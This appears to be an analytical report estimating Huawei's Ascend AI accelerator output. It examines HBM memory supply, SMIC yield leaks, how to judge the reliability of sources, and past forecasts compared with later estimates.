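The lower bandwidth matters most during decode, the stage when a language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has to reread its weights for each token. It matters less during prefill, the earlier stage when the model processes the user's whole prompt, because prefill needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte read from memory. If each decode step reads 64 GB (an illustrative figure), the 950PR can run at most 25 steps a second and the 950DT about 62. An accelerator can process many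 users' answers in the same step, but each user still waits for every step.

Huawei therefore sells the 950PR mainly for prefill. A company could pair it with a 950DT for decode, but a large stock of 950PRs wouldn't make up for missing 950DTs. Patel and colleagues doubted that slower memory was suitable at all for leading language models at large scale. The 950PR and 950DT look the same in a count of accelerators or a total of their arithmetic speed.

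In September 2026, a 950PR cost more than 80,000 yuan and a 950DT more than 250,000, according to TrendForce. The two chips use the same logic dies, so most of the price difference probably reflects the memory and its scarcity. At 6.9 yuan to the dollar, the 950DT price is about $36,000, well above the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed.

Using slower memory also lets Huawei buy the ordinary memory that is CXMT's main business. The 750,000 950PRs would need about 120 million GB at an 80% packaging yield. If a wafer of ordinary memory provides 1,200 GB, about three times the figure in the HBM calculation above, Huawei would need about 100,000 wafers a year, or 3% of CXMT's capacity at the end of 2025. Memory would then no longer limit output of this chip, but SMIC's logic yield or the packaging plants' capacity could.

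However, sources disagree about what the memory is. Epoch AI thinks it resembles LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones. A purported image of the 950PR shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM, and CXMT was making very little HBM when the chip entered mass production in early 2026. Epoch AI also thinks CXMT may have designed a custom or hybrid memory for Huawei.

Huawei calls the 950PR's memory HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* (2025) reported that the company planned to ship the chip with in-house HBM named HiBL 1.0. Shan and Patel, who tested a 950PR in October 2026, also describe it as having 128 GiB of HBM. Their published software readout lists that capacity under "HBM-Usage", but the software is Huawei's, so the heading is not independent evidence of how the memory is built. According to TrendForce, Huawei has not disclosed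 where or how the memory is made.

Some of the disagreement may be about the meaning of "HBM". Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to use custom HBM that doesn't follow the industry standard, and a stacked memory with a slower connection could fit both descriptions. But the production figures support Epoch AI's view that the 950PR doesn't use ordinary HBM. At 5,000 HBM wafers a month and 16 stacks of 24 GB per wafer, CXMT could have supplied memory for about 12,000 950PRs a month in early 2026, while the reported target requires 62,500. Either the memory is easier to make than ordinary HBM, the target is much too high for early 2026, or CXMT makes far more HBM than SemiAnalysis believes.

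Memory capacity also varies between cards. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* describes a card based on the 950PR with 112 GB and 1.56 petaflops, compared with the chip's full 128 GB and 2 petaflops. The card has exactly an eighth less memory, as would happen if Huawei switched off one of eight equal sections. This fits Shan and Patel's account that Huawei grades memory as well as logic. Estimates that assume 128 GB for every 950PR may therefore slightly overstate the memory Huawei needs.

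### What a teardown could check

A teardown could settle the dispute over the 950PR, because HBM stacks have vertical copper connections running through them and sit close to the logic, while LPDDR usually comes in separate sealed packages with far fewer contacts. A cross-section would also identify the memory maker if the die matched a known design. For example, TechInsights' *SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* identifies the memory in an Nvidia Grace Hopper chip as six 16 GB HBM3 stacks from SK Hynix, made on the company's 1z process.

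The table lists the main inputs to Epoch AI's estimate.

| Input | Assumed value | What a teardown could show |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign stockpile | 13 million stacks | Whether a sample came from it, but not its size |
| Huawei's share of the stockpile | 80% | Only whether rivals' accelerators contain the same memory |
| Memory in a 950DT | 96 GB in four stacks | Number, height and maker of the stacks |
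| Memory in a 950PR | Resembles LPDDR | The type and probably the maker |
| Packaging yield | 80% | Nothing, because the failed packages are missing |
| Price of smuggled HBM | $15 per GB | Nothing |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 75% | Only whether rivals also use it |
| Time from wafer to accelerator | Five months | The gap between the date codes on the memory and the package |

A 950DT containing recently made foreign HBM would be evidence that smuggling continued after the controls, but finding even a hundred of them would not show how much memory had been smuggled.

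Packaging capacity is another gap in the evidence. For TSMC, Epoch AI can use published estimates of 65,000 to 75,000 packaging wafers a month at the end of 2025, but its Huawei model assumes that memory limits output before packaging does. Epoch AI says its figures for domestic output would still be useful as upper bounds if packaging plants or SMIC turned out to be the limit.

### How the errors combine

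The estimate of accelerators with Chinese HBM multiplies several uncertain quantities, including wafers, yield, Huawei's share and packaging yield. Suppose an analyst knows each of four inputs only within a factor of 1.5 either way. Errors in a product add up on a logarithmic scale, and independent errors partly cancel. If input *i* is uncertain by a factor *f*ᵢ, the combined factor is

$$F = \exp\left(\sqrt{\sum_i (\ln f_i)^2}\right)$$

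If four inputs are each uncertain by a factor of 1.5, the sum under the square root is 4(ln 1.5)², its root is 2 ln 1.5, and the combined factor is 1.5² = 2.25. A central estimate of 240,000 would then have a range of about 107,000 to 540,000.

The errors are probably correlated, because several of the inputs come from SemiAnalysis, including CXMT's wafer allocation. Epoch AI also relies mainly on SemiAnalysis for the number of 910Cs Huawei made in 2025, because SemiAnalysis had the most detailed estimate. A firm that is too optimistic about Chinese manufacturing may overestimate wafers, yield and growth together. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of errors, the combined factor would be about 3.6. If all four errors were perfectly correlated, it would be 1.5⁴, or about 5.

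Correlated errors can also partly cancel. The remaining stockpile depends on the number of stacks China bought minus the number Huawei used, so if SemiAnalysis has overestimated both, the subtraction removes some of the error.

Adding the estimates for each kind of accelerator reduces the relative error if their errors are independent, but the largest product line still affects the total most. If the 950PR target is 30% too high, the total falls by 225,000 units, nearly as many as all the 950DTs with Chinese HBM.

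An analyst who applies the scarcest-input rule by taking the smaller of two central estimates will tend to overestimate production when those estimates are close. Suppose the supply of logic could support either 800,000 or 1.2 million accelerators, with equal odds, and the same is true of memory, independently. Each averages 1 million, but Huawei can make 1.2 million only if both supplies are high, which happens a quarter of the time. Average output is therefore 900,000, below the 1 million that the rule gives.

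Better information about one input narrows the overall estimate only slightly. If a teardown established one of the four inputs exactly and the other three each remained uncertain by a factor of 1.5, the combined uncertainty would fall from a factor of 2.25 to about 2.0.

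## Leaked and official figures, and how to read them

Most published figures for yield and production plans come from employees, customers, officials and dealers, who usually speak anonymously.

### The yield claims

In November 2024, a Reuters story in the Taipei Times (2024) put the yield of Huawei's new Ascend 910C at about 20%, based on one source briefed on the results. It put the older 910B's yield at about 50%. On 24 February 2025, the Financial Times reported, from two people with knowledge of the matter, that Huawei had raised the yield of its "latest AI chips" to almost 40%, from 20% about a year earlier. According to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), the same story reported that the Ascend line was profitable for the first time and that Huawei was aiming for a 60% yield. In March, CSIS cited industry sources who said the Financial Times was wrong and the yield was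 still 20%.

The two Reuters figures can't both be die yields on the same process, because the 910C contains two dies of the 910B's design. Huawei also made no 910Cs in 2024, according to TrendForce's summary of the Financial Times story. The 20% figure from early 2024 therefore probably referred to the 910B, whose yield Reuters put at 50% later that year.

Different definitions of a good die could explain much of the gap between the CSIS and Financial Times yield figures. CSIS's source counted only dies with no defects that affect performance, about 16 of the 80 on a wafer. An unknown share of the others worked with reduced performance. The Financial Times defined yield as "the percentage of functional chips made on its production line", which could include those weaker dies.

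The earlier example of a 665 mm² die, with 25 cores covering an illustrative 400 mm², shows how much this matters. If 20% of the dies are perfect, the Poisson model gives the following yields for the same wafer.

| Dies counted as good | Yield |
|---|---|
| All 25 cores work | 20% |
| At least 24 cores work | 40% |
| At least 20 cores work | 53% |

One SMIC wafer could therefore have produced the CSIS figure, the Financial Times figure and Reuters' 910B figure. The middle row depends on the assumed core area, and would be 35% for 300 mm² of cores and 45% for 500 mm². The match doesn't prove that the sources counted this way, but it shows that the 20% and 40% figures don't necessarily contradict each other about the factory.

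The meaning of a yield figure also depends on which stages of production it covers. CSIS's sources said that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. If the 40% covered the whole process from wafer to finished accelerator, the die yield would have been about 53%. If the 40% was the die yield, the yield for the whole process would have been about 30%.

Mizuho Securities, a brokerage, also estimated a 30% yield in 2025 but didn't specify which product it meant. According to Wccftech, Mizuho wrote that "yields at key foundry SMIC remain fairly low, we estimate ~30%". The figure can't apply to SMIC's phone chips, because a process with a 30% yield on a 140 mm² die would yield about 0.3% on an Ascend die. Mizuho probably meant large AI dies. It cited no source for its estimate, so the number could be the midpoint between the published 20% and 40%.

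The most recent of these figures concerns Cambricon, a Chinese rival to Huawei in AI chips. Bloomberg reported a yield of about 20% on the company's largest dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Cambricon uses SMIC's N+2 process, which SMIC also uses for the 910B dies it makes, so this is some evidence that the process was still difficult in late 2025. But the report gives no die size, and the flaw rate implied by a 20% yield depends on it. The rate would be 0.32 fatal flaws per cm² on a 500 mm² die and 0.20 on an 800 mm² die.

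### Translating the percentages

The table converts each claimed yield for a 665 mm² die, treating it as a die yield and using the Poisson model. The last two columns assume that 75% of packages survive and that SMIC makes every die.

| Die yield | Fatal flaws per cm² | Yield of a 140 mm² phone chip | 910Cs per wafer | Wafers a month for 600,000 910Cs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 | 71% | 6 | 8,300 |
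| 30% | 0.18 | 78% | 9 | 5,600 |
| 40% | 0.14 | 82% | 12 | 4,200 |

CSIS put SMIC's yield on Huawei's phone processors at 50% to 70%, which fits the 20% row best. This match only weakly supports the 20% figure, because both numbers appear in the same CSIS study. If flaws cluster, the support is weaker still, because a 70% yield on the phone chip would then be compatible with a yield of 26% or more on the large die.

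Flaw density also lets us compare companies. CSIS reports a defect-free yield of about 41.5% for Nvidia's accelerators when they moved to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020. For Nvidia's 826 mm² die, that implies about 0.11 fatal flaws per cm². At that density, a 665 mm² die would have yielded 49%. A 40% yield for Huawei would have been good but still worse than TSMC's early result.

The comparison also casts doubt on the Reuters story's claim that advanced chips need yields above 70% to be commercially viable. Reaching 70% on an Ascend-sized die would require a defect density of 0.05 per cm², half of TSMC's in 2020, when Nvidia was selling its chips very profitably. The 70% threshold may be reasonable for phone chips, but it isn't a sensible test of whether Huawei can afford to make Ascends.

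### Targets, capacity and shipments

Reports of production volumes mix up plans, limits and results. CSIS's sources said that SMIC was targeting a capacity of 50,000 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2025. CSIS calculated that devoting all of it to the 910C would give 800,000 good dies a month, enough for 400,000 accelerators before packaging losses, but said SMIC was unlikely to do so. The 400,000 figure is therefore a limit calculated from a target rather than a forecast of Huawei's output.

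Gulf News reported that the 2026 plan described by Bloomberg's sources, for 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies, relied partly on dies already in stock and on Huawei's own yield estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that the plan included 700,000 dies from stock and 900,000 from SMIC at an assumed 40% yield, which would require about 28,000 wafers for the year. If the yield were really 20%, the same wafers would give 450,000 dies, and the total would be 1.15 million. Halving the yield would cut the total by only 28% because the stock would be unaffected, so the total would partly hide the yield shortfall.

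The same sources put the 2025 total at up to a million dies. The 300,000 910Cs that Huawei planned to sell or keep would use 600,000 of them, leaving enough for up to 400,000 single-die 910Bs, or 700,000 accelerators at most. Patel and colleagues expected 805,000 accelerators, only 15% more. But 653,000 of those were 910Cs, so their estimate required about 1.46 million dies, 46% more than Bloomberg's maximum. The accelerator totals are closer than the die totals because Patel and colleagues expected a much larger share of the accelerators to have two dies.

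The Wall Street Journal's figure of 1.5 million for 2026, which Epoch AI cites, is for accelerators, while Bloomberg's 1.6 million is for dies, so the Journal's figure doesn't confirm Bloomberg's. If nearly all of the 1.5 million accelerators have two logic dies, they need about 3 million dies. Many are Ascend 950s, which have smaller dies, so the difference in silicon is smaller than the difference in die count. With Epoch AI's mix of chips, the Journal's total still needs at least a third more silicon than Bloomberg's.

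Targets from different companies can't be added together either. Cambricon wanted to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output, with up to 300,000 of them Siyuan 590 and 690 models. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC would have to rebalance its commitments to several important customers to make that possible. Huawei presumably also counted on getting enough wafers from SMIC for its own plan. Both plans also need scarce HBM.

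Official statements can be just as hard to interpret. In September 2026 Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, claimed that Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia's in sales in China. The company conceded that Nvidia's share was hard to establish and relied on data it had received, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). The claim includes no sales figure, and Huawei could lead the market with modest output if Nvidia sold very little there. A year earlier, Nvidia had told investors that it recorded no sales of the H20, its model made for China, in the latest quarter.

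### Who gains from a figure

Huawei wants customers to believe that it can deliver, because they must spend time and money rewriting software for the Ascend. It can also benefit from appearing short of chips, since worried customers order early and accept higher prices. So even if a leak were known to come from Huawei, readers could not tell from that whether its figures were too high or too low.

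Governments also have policies to defend. The American government's estimate that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascends in 2025 made its export controls look effective. Beijing wants to show that China can do without foreign suppliers. Yet according to Patel and colleagues, it asked American officials during trade talks to relax the controls on HBM, but did not ask for access to TSMC or lithography machines. Beijing has little reason to reveal a weakness, so the request is better evidence of a memory shortage than a statement about memory would be, though it could also have been a bargaining tactic.

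Nvidia benefits from high estimates of Huawei's output. If Huawei can supply China anyway, export controls cost Nvidia sales without holding China back much. CSIS reports that Nvidia earned $17 billion from Chinese customers in the financial year that ended in January 2025.

Research organisations have policy positions too. SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues work, argued for tighter controls on memory and told the American government about a smuggling route before publishing it. Its 2025 article presented Huawei as a serious threat held back by a shortage of HBM, and an advocate of controls would want both to be true. CSIS also favours strict enforcement, yet its study included figures that suggest the controls were failing, such as the 2 million TSMC dies and SMIC's growing capacity. That makes its low yield figure somewhat more credible, because its sources were not simply playing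 down Huawei's progress.

Brokerages mostly sell research to investors, and Mizuho had little to gain from exaggerating SMIC's problems. Lack of effort is a more likely weakness, since an analyst writing mainly about other companies has little reason to investigate a yield figure mentioned in half a sentence.

### Was the 40% leak planted?

The leak was convenient for Huawei. On 17 February 2025, a week before the story, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that his concerns about China's lack of advanced chip production had eased, according to CSIS. Huawei was also about to sell the 910C in quantity, and the story gave customers good news about yield, profits and future improvement. Three months before the story, Reuters had reported that low yields were forcing Huawei to cut its production targets. CSIS's sources later denied the story's central number.

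A convenient leak can still be true. The claimed rise in SMIC's yield from 20% to 40% in a year means that its losses fell from 80% to 60%. The slowest company in Leachman and Berglund's survey of chipmakers cut its losses by 2.1% a month, which would have taken SMIC from 20% to 38% in a year. The claimed improvement, though it sounds dramatic, was therefore ordinary by industry standards.

CSIS's account gives a reason to expect SMIC's yields to improve. SMIC lacked the inspection and measurement tools that engineers need to find the causes of failure. CSIS's sources said that in late 2024 SMIC negotiated to buy unused American equipment from SiEn, Pengxinxu and Huawei's Dongguan factory, and that it completed the deal in early 2025. Wafers take months to pass through a factory, so these machines can hardly have affected a yield reported that February.

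Some leaks about Chinese chips have proved right. American plans to restrict HBM sales to China leaked to Bloomberg in August 2024, and the controls followed in December. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg about the TSMC die in the 910B in October 2024, and TechInsights later found dies of the same design in the 910C. But these leaks concerned a rule and a physical object, which others could eventually check. SMIC has never published a yield for the Ascend, so outsiders have been unable to catch a false leak about it. Accurate leaks on other subjects are therefore weak evidence that leaks about yield are accurate.

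The simplest reading is that both figures were roughly right, with about 20% of the dies perfect and about 40% good enough to sell. If so, the Financial Times figure is more useful for estimating how many Ascends Huawei could make, but some would be lower-grade models, which CSIS's sources said few customers wanted. The leak could also have been exaggerated, so 20% to 40% is a reasonable range for early 2025.

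The range is now old. If 20% was right in February 2025, the slowest learning rate in Leachman's survey would put yield at about 50% by December 2026, and the average rate would put it at 82%. The Cambricon report is evidence against the average rate, but nobody has published a comparable figure for N+3.

### How one leak becomes several

TrendForce summarised the Financial Times story the next day. Tsai and Li rewrote it for DIGITIMES in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, and DIGITIMES Asia (2025) turned that article into a press release on 26 February. The Manila Times and two small local newspapers in the United States, the Salamanca Press and The Bradford Era, carried the release. A search for the 40% figure would turn up at least six publications, all repeating what the same two people had told one newspaper.

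The effect on a reader's confidence can be large. Suppose a report is twice as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. With *n* independent reports, the odds that the claim is true become

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times 2^n$$

If each independent report doubles the odds that a figure is correct, a reader who starts at even odds should be 97% confident (32 to 1) after five of them. If four of the five copied the first, the reader should be only 67% confident (2 to 1).

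Reports that repeat a leaked figure often change the claim as well. *Huawei's Ascend 910C Chip Reportedly Achieves Yield Rates Equal To NVIDIA's H100*, by Zuhair, quotes a Financial Times sentence that refers only to Huawei's latest AI chips. Tsai and Li assigned the figure to the 910C, and Zuhair's headline added the comparison with Nvidia. That comparison conflicts with the rest of the leak, in which Huawei was still aiming for 60% to match industry standards.

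Mizuho's estimate changed in a similar way when it was repeated. TechNode, citing Wccftech, reported a yield for SMIC as a yield for the 910C and presented "potentially" 700,000 units as a shipment forecast. Asia Times wrote that Huawei was "announcing plans" to make 600,000 910Cs, but the plans came from Bloomberg's anonymous sources, and Huawei had not responded to a request for comment.

A rebuttal can address a different claim from the one originally reported. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's chipmakers wanted to triple the country's output of AI chips in 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China aims to triple AI chip output, reducing Nvidia’s dependency* (2025). A month later, Bloomberg's sources called it unrealistic for Chinese companies to triple their "overall semiconductor production". Overall production includes huge numbers of ordinary chips, so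 tripling it in a year would be far harder. Either Bloomberg described the earlier report loosely or its sources rejected a claim that the Financial Times had not made.

Shared details can help identify reports that repeat the same source. Reports that give the same figures of 40%, 20% and 60%, with the same plan for 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs, almost certainly have one origin. Separate reporting usually produces some disagreement, as it did when CSIS asked its own sources. Even two newspapers with different sources may not be independent if both sources have seen the same Huawei plan. Their agreement would then be good evidence that the plan exists, but not that SMIC can carry it out.

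### The request to bring your own memory

In early November 2026 The Information reported that Huawei had told some customers that its next flagship accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. Huawei had asked some customers to find the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) themselves, according to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). The reporters spoke to smugglers, Huawei customers and other people familiar with the company's supply chain.

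One way to smuggle HBM into China uses decoy processors. American rules ban exports of HBM on its own, but whether a packaged chip can be exported depends on its processor. A smuggler's design firm makes processors too weak for any data centre, and packaging companies outside China attach the restricted memory. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland, where workshops remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many of the memory stacks crack or warp during removal.

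The story gives no volumes, seizures or failure rates, as TechRadar pointed out, so it can't be used to calculate how many 960DTs Huawei will make. The broker quoted a price of about $4,000 for a unit of HBM3E, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If the unit is a 24 GB stack, that is about $167 per gigabyte, eleven times the price Epoch AI used to estimate smuggling. But one quotation may not be typical of the market, and the broker benefits if customers expect high prices.

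The request to customers is much stronger evidence than the price. Huawei has little reason to invent the request, because admitting that it can't obtain enough memory is embarrassing and makes its product harder to buy. The customers who received the request would also know about it first-hand.

Two other reports support the idea of a memory shortage. In September, Huawei and Cambricon had sharply raised prices as memory costs soared, according to three people cited in Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). A week later, Huawei publicly admitted that it could not meet demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). Strong demand could explain the admission and much of the price rise even if memory were plentiful. But it would not explain why Huawei asked buyers to find their own memory, so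 the November report is the most specific of the three.

The report also weakens Huawei's official schedule as evidence of production capacity. The company plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie notes that the training version, presumably the 960DT, is now due three quarters earlier than planned. Huawei can launch an accelerator with a small amount of smuggled memory, so the earlier date is little indication of how many it can make.

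If customers do supply the memory, Huawei's output will be harder to count. An estimate based on Huawei's own memory purchases would miss accelerators that use customers' memory. An estimate based on orders could be too high, because a customer might order 10,000 accelerators and find memory for only 2,000.

The memory makers' denials do not contradict the report. SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020, yet TechInsights found the company's memory in a 910C. The denial and the finding can both be true if Huawei bought the memory through intermediaries.

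## Past forecasts compared with later estimates

Forecasts of Chinese chip output have been both too high and too low, sometimes by a factor of four or more. Scoring them takes care because no count of Ascend chips has been published, so old estimates are usually compared with newer ones.

### The 2023 surprise

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of equipment to Chinese factories making logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below. TechInsights had found a 7 nm SMIC chip that July, but only in a cryptocurrency miner. Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023. Five days later, TechInsights attributed the phone's processor to SMIC, according to Asia Times.

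On 19 September, Representative Issa told Raimondo at a House hearing that the phone proved China had reached 7 nm. Raimondo replied that the only good news, if there was any, was that "we don't have any evidence that they can manufacture seven nanometer at scale", according to the House transcript. Two weeks later, she told a Senate hearing that reports of the chip were "incredibly disturbing" and asked for "different tools" to enforce the controls, according to Fortune's *Why Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei smartphone incredibly disturbing* (2023).

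The comparison here uses Huawei's own count of 100 million Kirin products since 2023, which Yicai Global reported. Peng (2026), in *China smartphone shipments fall 0.6% in 2025; Huawei retakes top spot*, reports an IDC estimate that Huawei shipped 46.7 million phones in China in 2025. Even if only half of them had SMIC-made Kirins, that would be more than 23 million chips in a year.

Raimondo's sentence was probably accurate when she said it, because nobody outside Huawei and SMIC could have known the volume from a phone that had been on sale for three weeks. But she offered it as reassurance, and it was a poor guide to the next three years. SMIC must have started the wafers for those first phones by late spring. Some press coverage made her claim stronger. Van Gerven's *US finds no evidence that China can manufacture 7nm at scale* said American authorities didn't believe China could make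 advanced chips in high volume, which goes further than having no evidence that it could. The same article argued that SMIC's 7 nm chips should surprise nobody, because DUV machines can reach that node through multi-patterning. That argument has held up better than Raimondo's reassurance.

### Five forecasts for 2025

The American government gave the lowest forecast for 2025. In June, Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House hearing that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, a Reuters story. Kessler also warned against a false sense of security, because China was catching up quickly. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) included the warning but presented the upper limit as a single figure, saying Huawei would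 be able to make "just 200,000".

Other forecasts were much higher. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cited a reported Huawei target of 400,000 Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs. Mizuho expected more than 700,000 across all 910 models, according to Wccftech's *Huawei will likely sell over 700,000 units*. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected 805,000. Nvidia told the American government that Huawei would sell a million, according to The Wire China, which reviewed Nvidia's report. The table compares each forecast with Epoch AI's later estimate of 800,000.

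| Forecast | Made in | Ascends in 2025 | Compared with 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's reported target | Early 2025 | 400,000 | Half |
| Mizuho | May 2025 | Over 700,000 | Up to 12% below |
| Commerce Department | June 2025 | At most 200,000 | A quarter or less |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | 1% above |
| Nvidia | 2025 | 1,000,000 | 25% above |

Patel and colleagues had an advantage because two-thirds of the year was over when they published. The comparison is also partly circular. Epoch AI describes its Huawei figures as a synthesis of other analysts' work. Its 2025 total is about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, and for the 910C it followed SemiAnalysis over the lower figures from Bernstein and Bloomberg. Three-quarters of the units in Epoch AI's estimate, and about 87% of the computing power, therefore depend on the forecast that the estimate is being used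 to test.

IDC provides a second estimate, putting Huawei's 2025 shipments at about 812,000 units, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Outsiders can't tell how much IDC relies on figures from the vendors. For Cambricon, IDC estimated 116,000 units, and the company's annual report gives 117,436, of which Epoch AI thinks about 7,000 were cheap chips for small devices. IDC was within about 5% whether or not those chips are counted, but it may have used the sales figures that Cambricon publishes as a listed company.

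DIGITIMES' figures are harder to reconcile with the others. It expected Chinese vendors to ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, 136% more than the year before, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million cards from Chinese vendors in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. If Huawei had the same share of DIGITIMES' total as of IDC's, it shipped about 440,000 that year. Its share of the high-end market was probably larger, because DIGITIMES may have excluded weaker chips from other vendors.

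Epoch AI's estimates for other companies have been both too low and too high. For Nvidia, which reports its revenue in detail, Epoch AI's model gave 2.54 million Blackwell accelerators through October 2025. Nvidia disclosed 3 million, so the estimate was 15% too low. For Amazon's Trainium2, Epoch AI first published an estimate of 2.5 million, 1.8 times the 1.4 million that Amazon later disclosed. Huawei is closer to the Amazon case because it doesn't report its Ascend revenue. But even if the 800,000 estimate were also 1.8 times the true number, Huawei would have made about 440,000 Ascends, more than twice Kessler's ceiling.

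### Explaining the 200,000

The official figure of 200,000 is even harder to defend as a limit on capacity than as a forecast of production, because capacity is normally at least as large as output. Counting dies instead of accelerators also widens the gap, since the 800,000 Ascends in Epoch AI's estimate contained about 1.4 million logic dies.

The 200,000 figure makes more sense if officials left out the dies Huawei had obtained from TSMC. They knew about those dies, because government officials had told CSIS in March that Huawei had more than 2 million. The Wire China attributes the figure to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, as an estimate of how many advanced chips China could make. That wording suggests an estimate of domestic manufacturing, but Kessler's words, as reported, don't include that limit.

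This explanation passes a rough check. If all 200,000 chips were 910Cs, they would need 400,000 SMIC dies. At the 20% yield that CSIS's sources reported, each wafer supplies 16 good dies, so SMIC would have to start 25,000 wafers in the year, or about 2,100 a month. That is plausible for a company that was using most of its advanced wafers for phone chips. But Patel and colleagues thought SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for nearly 1.5 million Ascends. If they were right, the official figure was far too low even as a count of chips made with SMIC dies.

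Epoch AI suggests a narrower reading, in which the 200,000 covers only chips from an entirely Chinese supply chain, which would also exclude those with foreign memory. CXMT was putting only 5,000 wafers a month into HBM at the end of 2025. Even if it had done so all year, at the 16 good stacks per wafer calculated earlier, it would have made 960,000 stacks, enough for 120,000 910Cs. Production of entirely Chinese Ascends was probably close to zero, so under this reading almost any ceiling would be correct, including "at or below 200,000".

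Officials may also simply have been wrong. The Financial Times had estimated that Huawei made 200,000 910Bs in 2024, while other analysts said 400,000 to 450,000. An official who started from the lower figure and expected no growth would have forecast 200,000 for 2025, but there is no evidence that anyone did this.

The most likely explanation is that the figure left out the TSMC dies. Even so, it was a poor answer to the question lawmakers cared about, because Chinese AI companies could use an Ascend chip whether its dies were made in Shanghai or Taiwan.

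### SemiAnalysis' warning for 2026

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026. They estimated that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025 and that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They assumed that no smuggled memory would arrive. They also wrote that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make even a million Ascends.

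Epoch AI now estimates 1.5 million for 2026, about five times the earlier forecast. The year hasn't ended, and half of the estimate is a reported production target. The difference between the two figures has three sources.

Smuggling accounts for about 230,000 units in Epoch AI's model, but the condition excluded it, so counting these units against the forecast would be unfair. Another 280,000 are 910Cs that use foreign memory left over from 2025, which SemiAnalysis had expected Huawei to have used up. The remaining 750,000 are Ascend 950PRs, which do not use ordinary HBM in Epoch AI's model and reflect Huawei's adaptation to the shortage.

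SemiAnalysis had rejected slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei found a use for it in the 950PR. Huawei was probably already working on the chip when the forecast came out in September 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that customers received samples in January 2026. A new accelerator takes many months to design and make.

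Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM is close to SemiAnalysis' forecast, but the two use different numbers of stacks per accelerator. SemiAnalysis assumed eight, while Epoch AI's total consists of Ascend 950DTs, which have four. Allowing for packaging losses, Epoch AI's figure implies about 1.2 million stacks for Huawei, well below the 2 million that SemiAnalysis expected from CXMT. The estimates are also not fully independent, because both use SemiAnalysis' wafer numbers for CXMT.

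Measuring output in computing power makes the forecast look better. By Epoch AI's conversion, a 910C equals about 0.8 of an Nvidia H100 and an Ascend 950 about 0.5. Huawei's 2025 output was worth 530,000 H100s, and its 2026 output should be worth 880,000. Without the 950PR, the 2026 figure would be about 510,000, slightly less than in 2025. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, as SemiAnalysis' scenario assumed, the 2026 figure would be about 120,000. SemiAnalysis was right that a shortage of HBM would sharply reduce output if nothing replaced it, but it underestimated how much Huawei could produce without it.

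### The estimates behind the H200 decision

In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China its H200, the best accelerator of the generation before Blackwell. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), a person familiar with the discussions said Trump had concluded that the sales posed less security risk because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance. Officials had compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910Cs, with an Nvidia system containing 72 Blackwell accelerators.

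US officials had concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* compared this forecast with Huawei's reported plan for 600,000. Part of a Bloomberg story, reposted by the blog Climateer Investing (2025), contrasted the forecast with the government's estimate of 200,000 for 2025. If both government figures used the same definition, Huawei's output would have had to grow at least tenfold in a year.

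The House Select Committee on China (2025) disputed the assessment in a letter to Lutnick on 12 December. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, argued that the CloudMatrix beat Nvidia's system only by using more than five times as many chips. He wrote that total computing power mattered more, and that the United States was far ahead in it. He also cited the TechInsights finding that the 910C's main parts came from Taiwan and South Korea, and argued that with TSMC's supply cut off, it was "far from clear" that China could make the chip at scale, or even at all. He asked for a briefing on the evidence by 15 January 2026.

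The committee was right to doubt the 3 million figure. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 430,000 910Cs, enough for about 1,100 CloudMatrix systems, whereas 3 million would be enough for 7,800. But the letter was too skeptical about production, because Huawei still had stocks of dies and memory after TSMC's supply ended.

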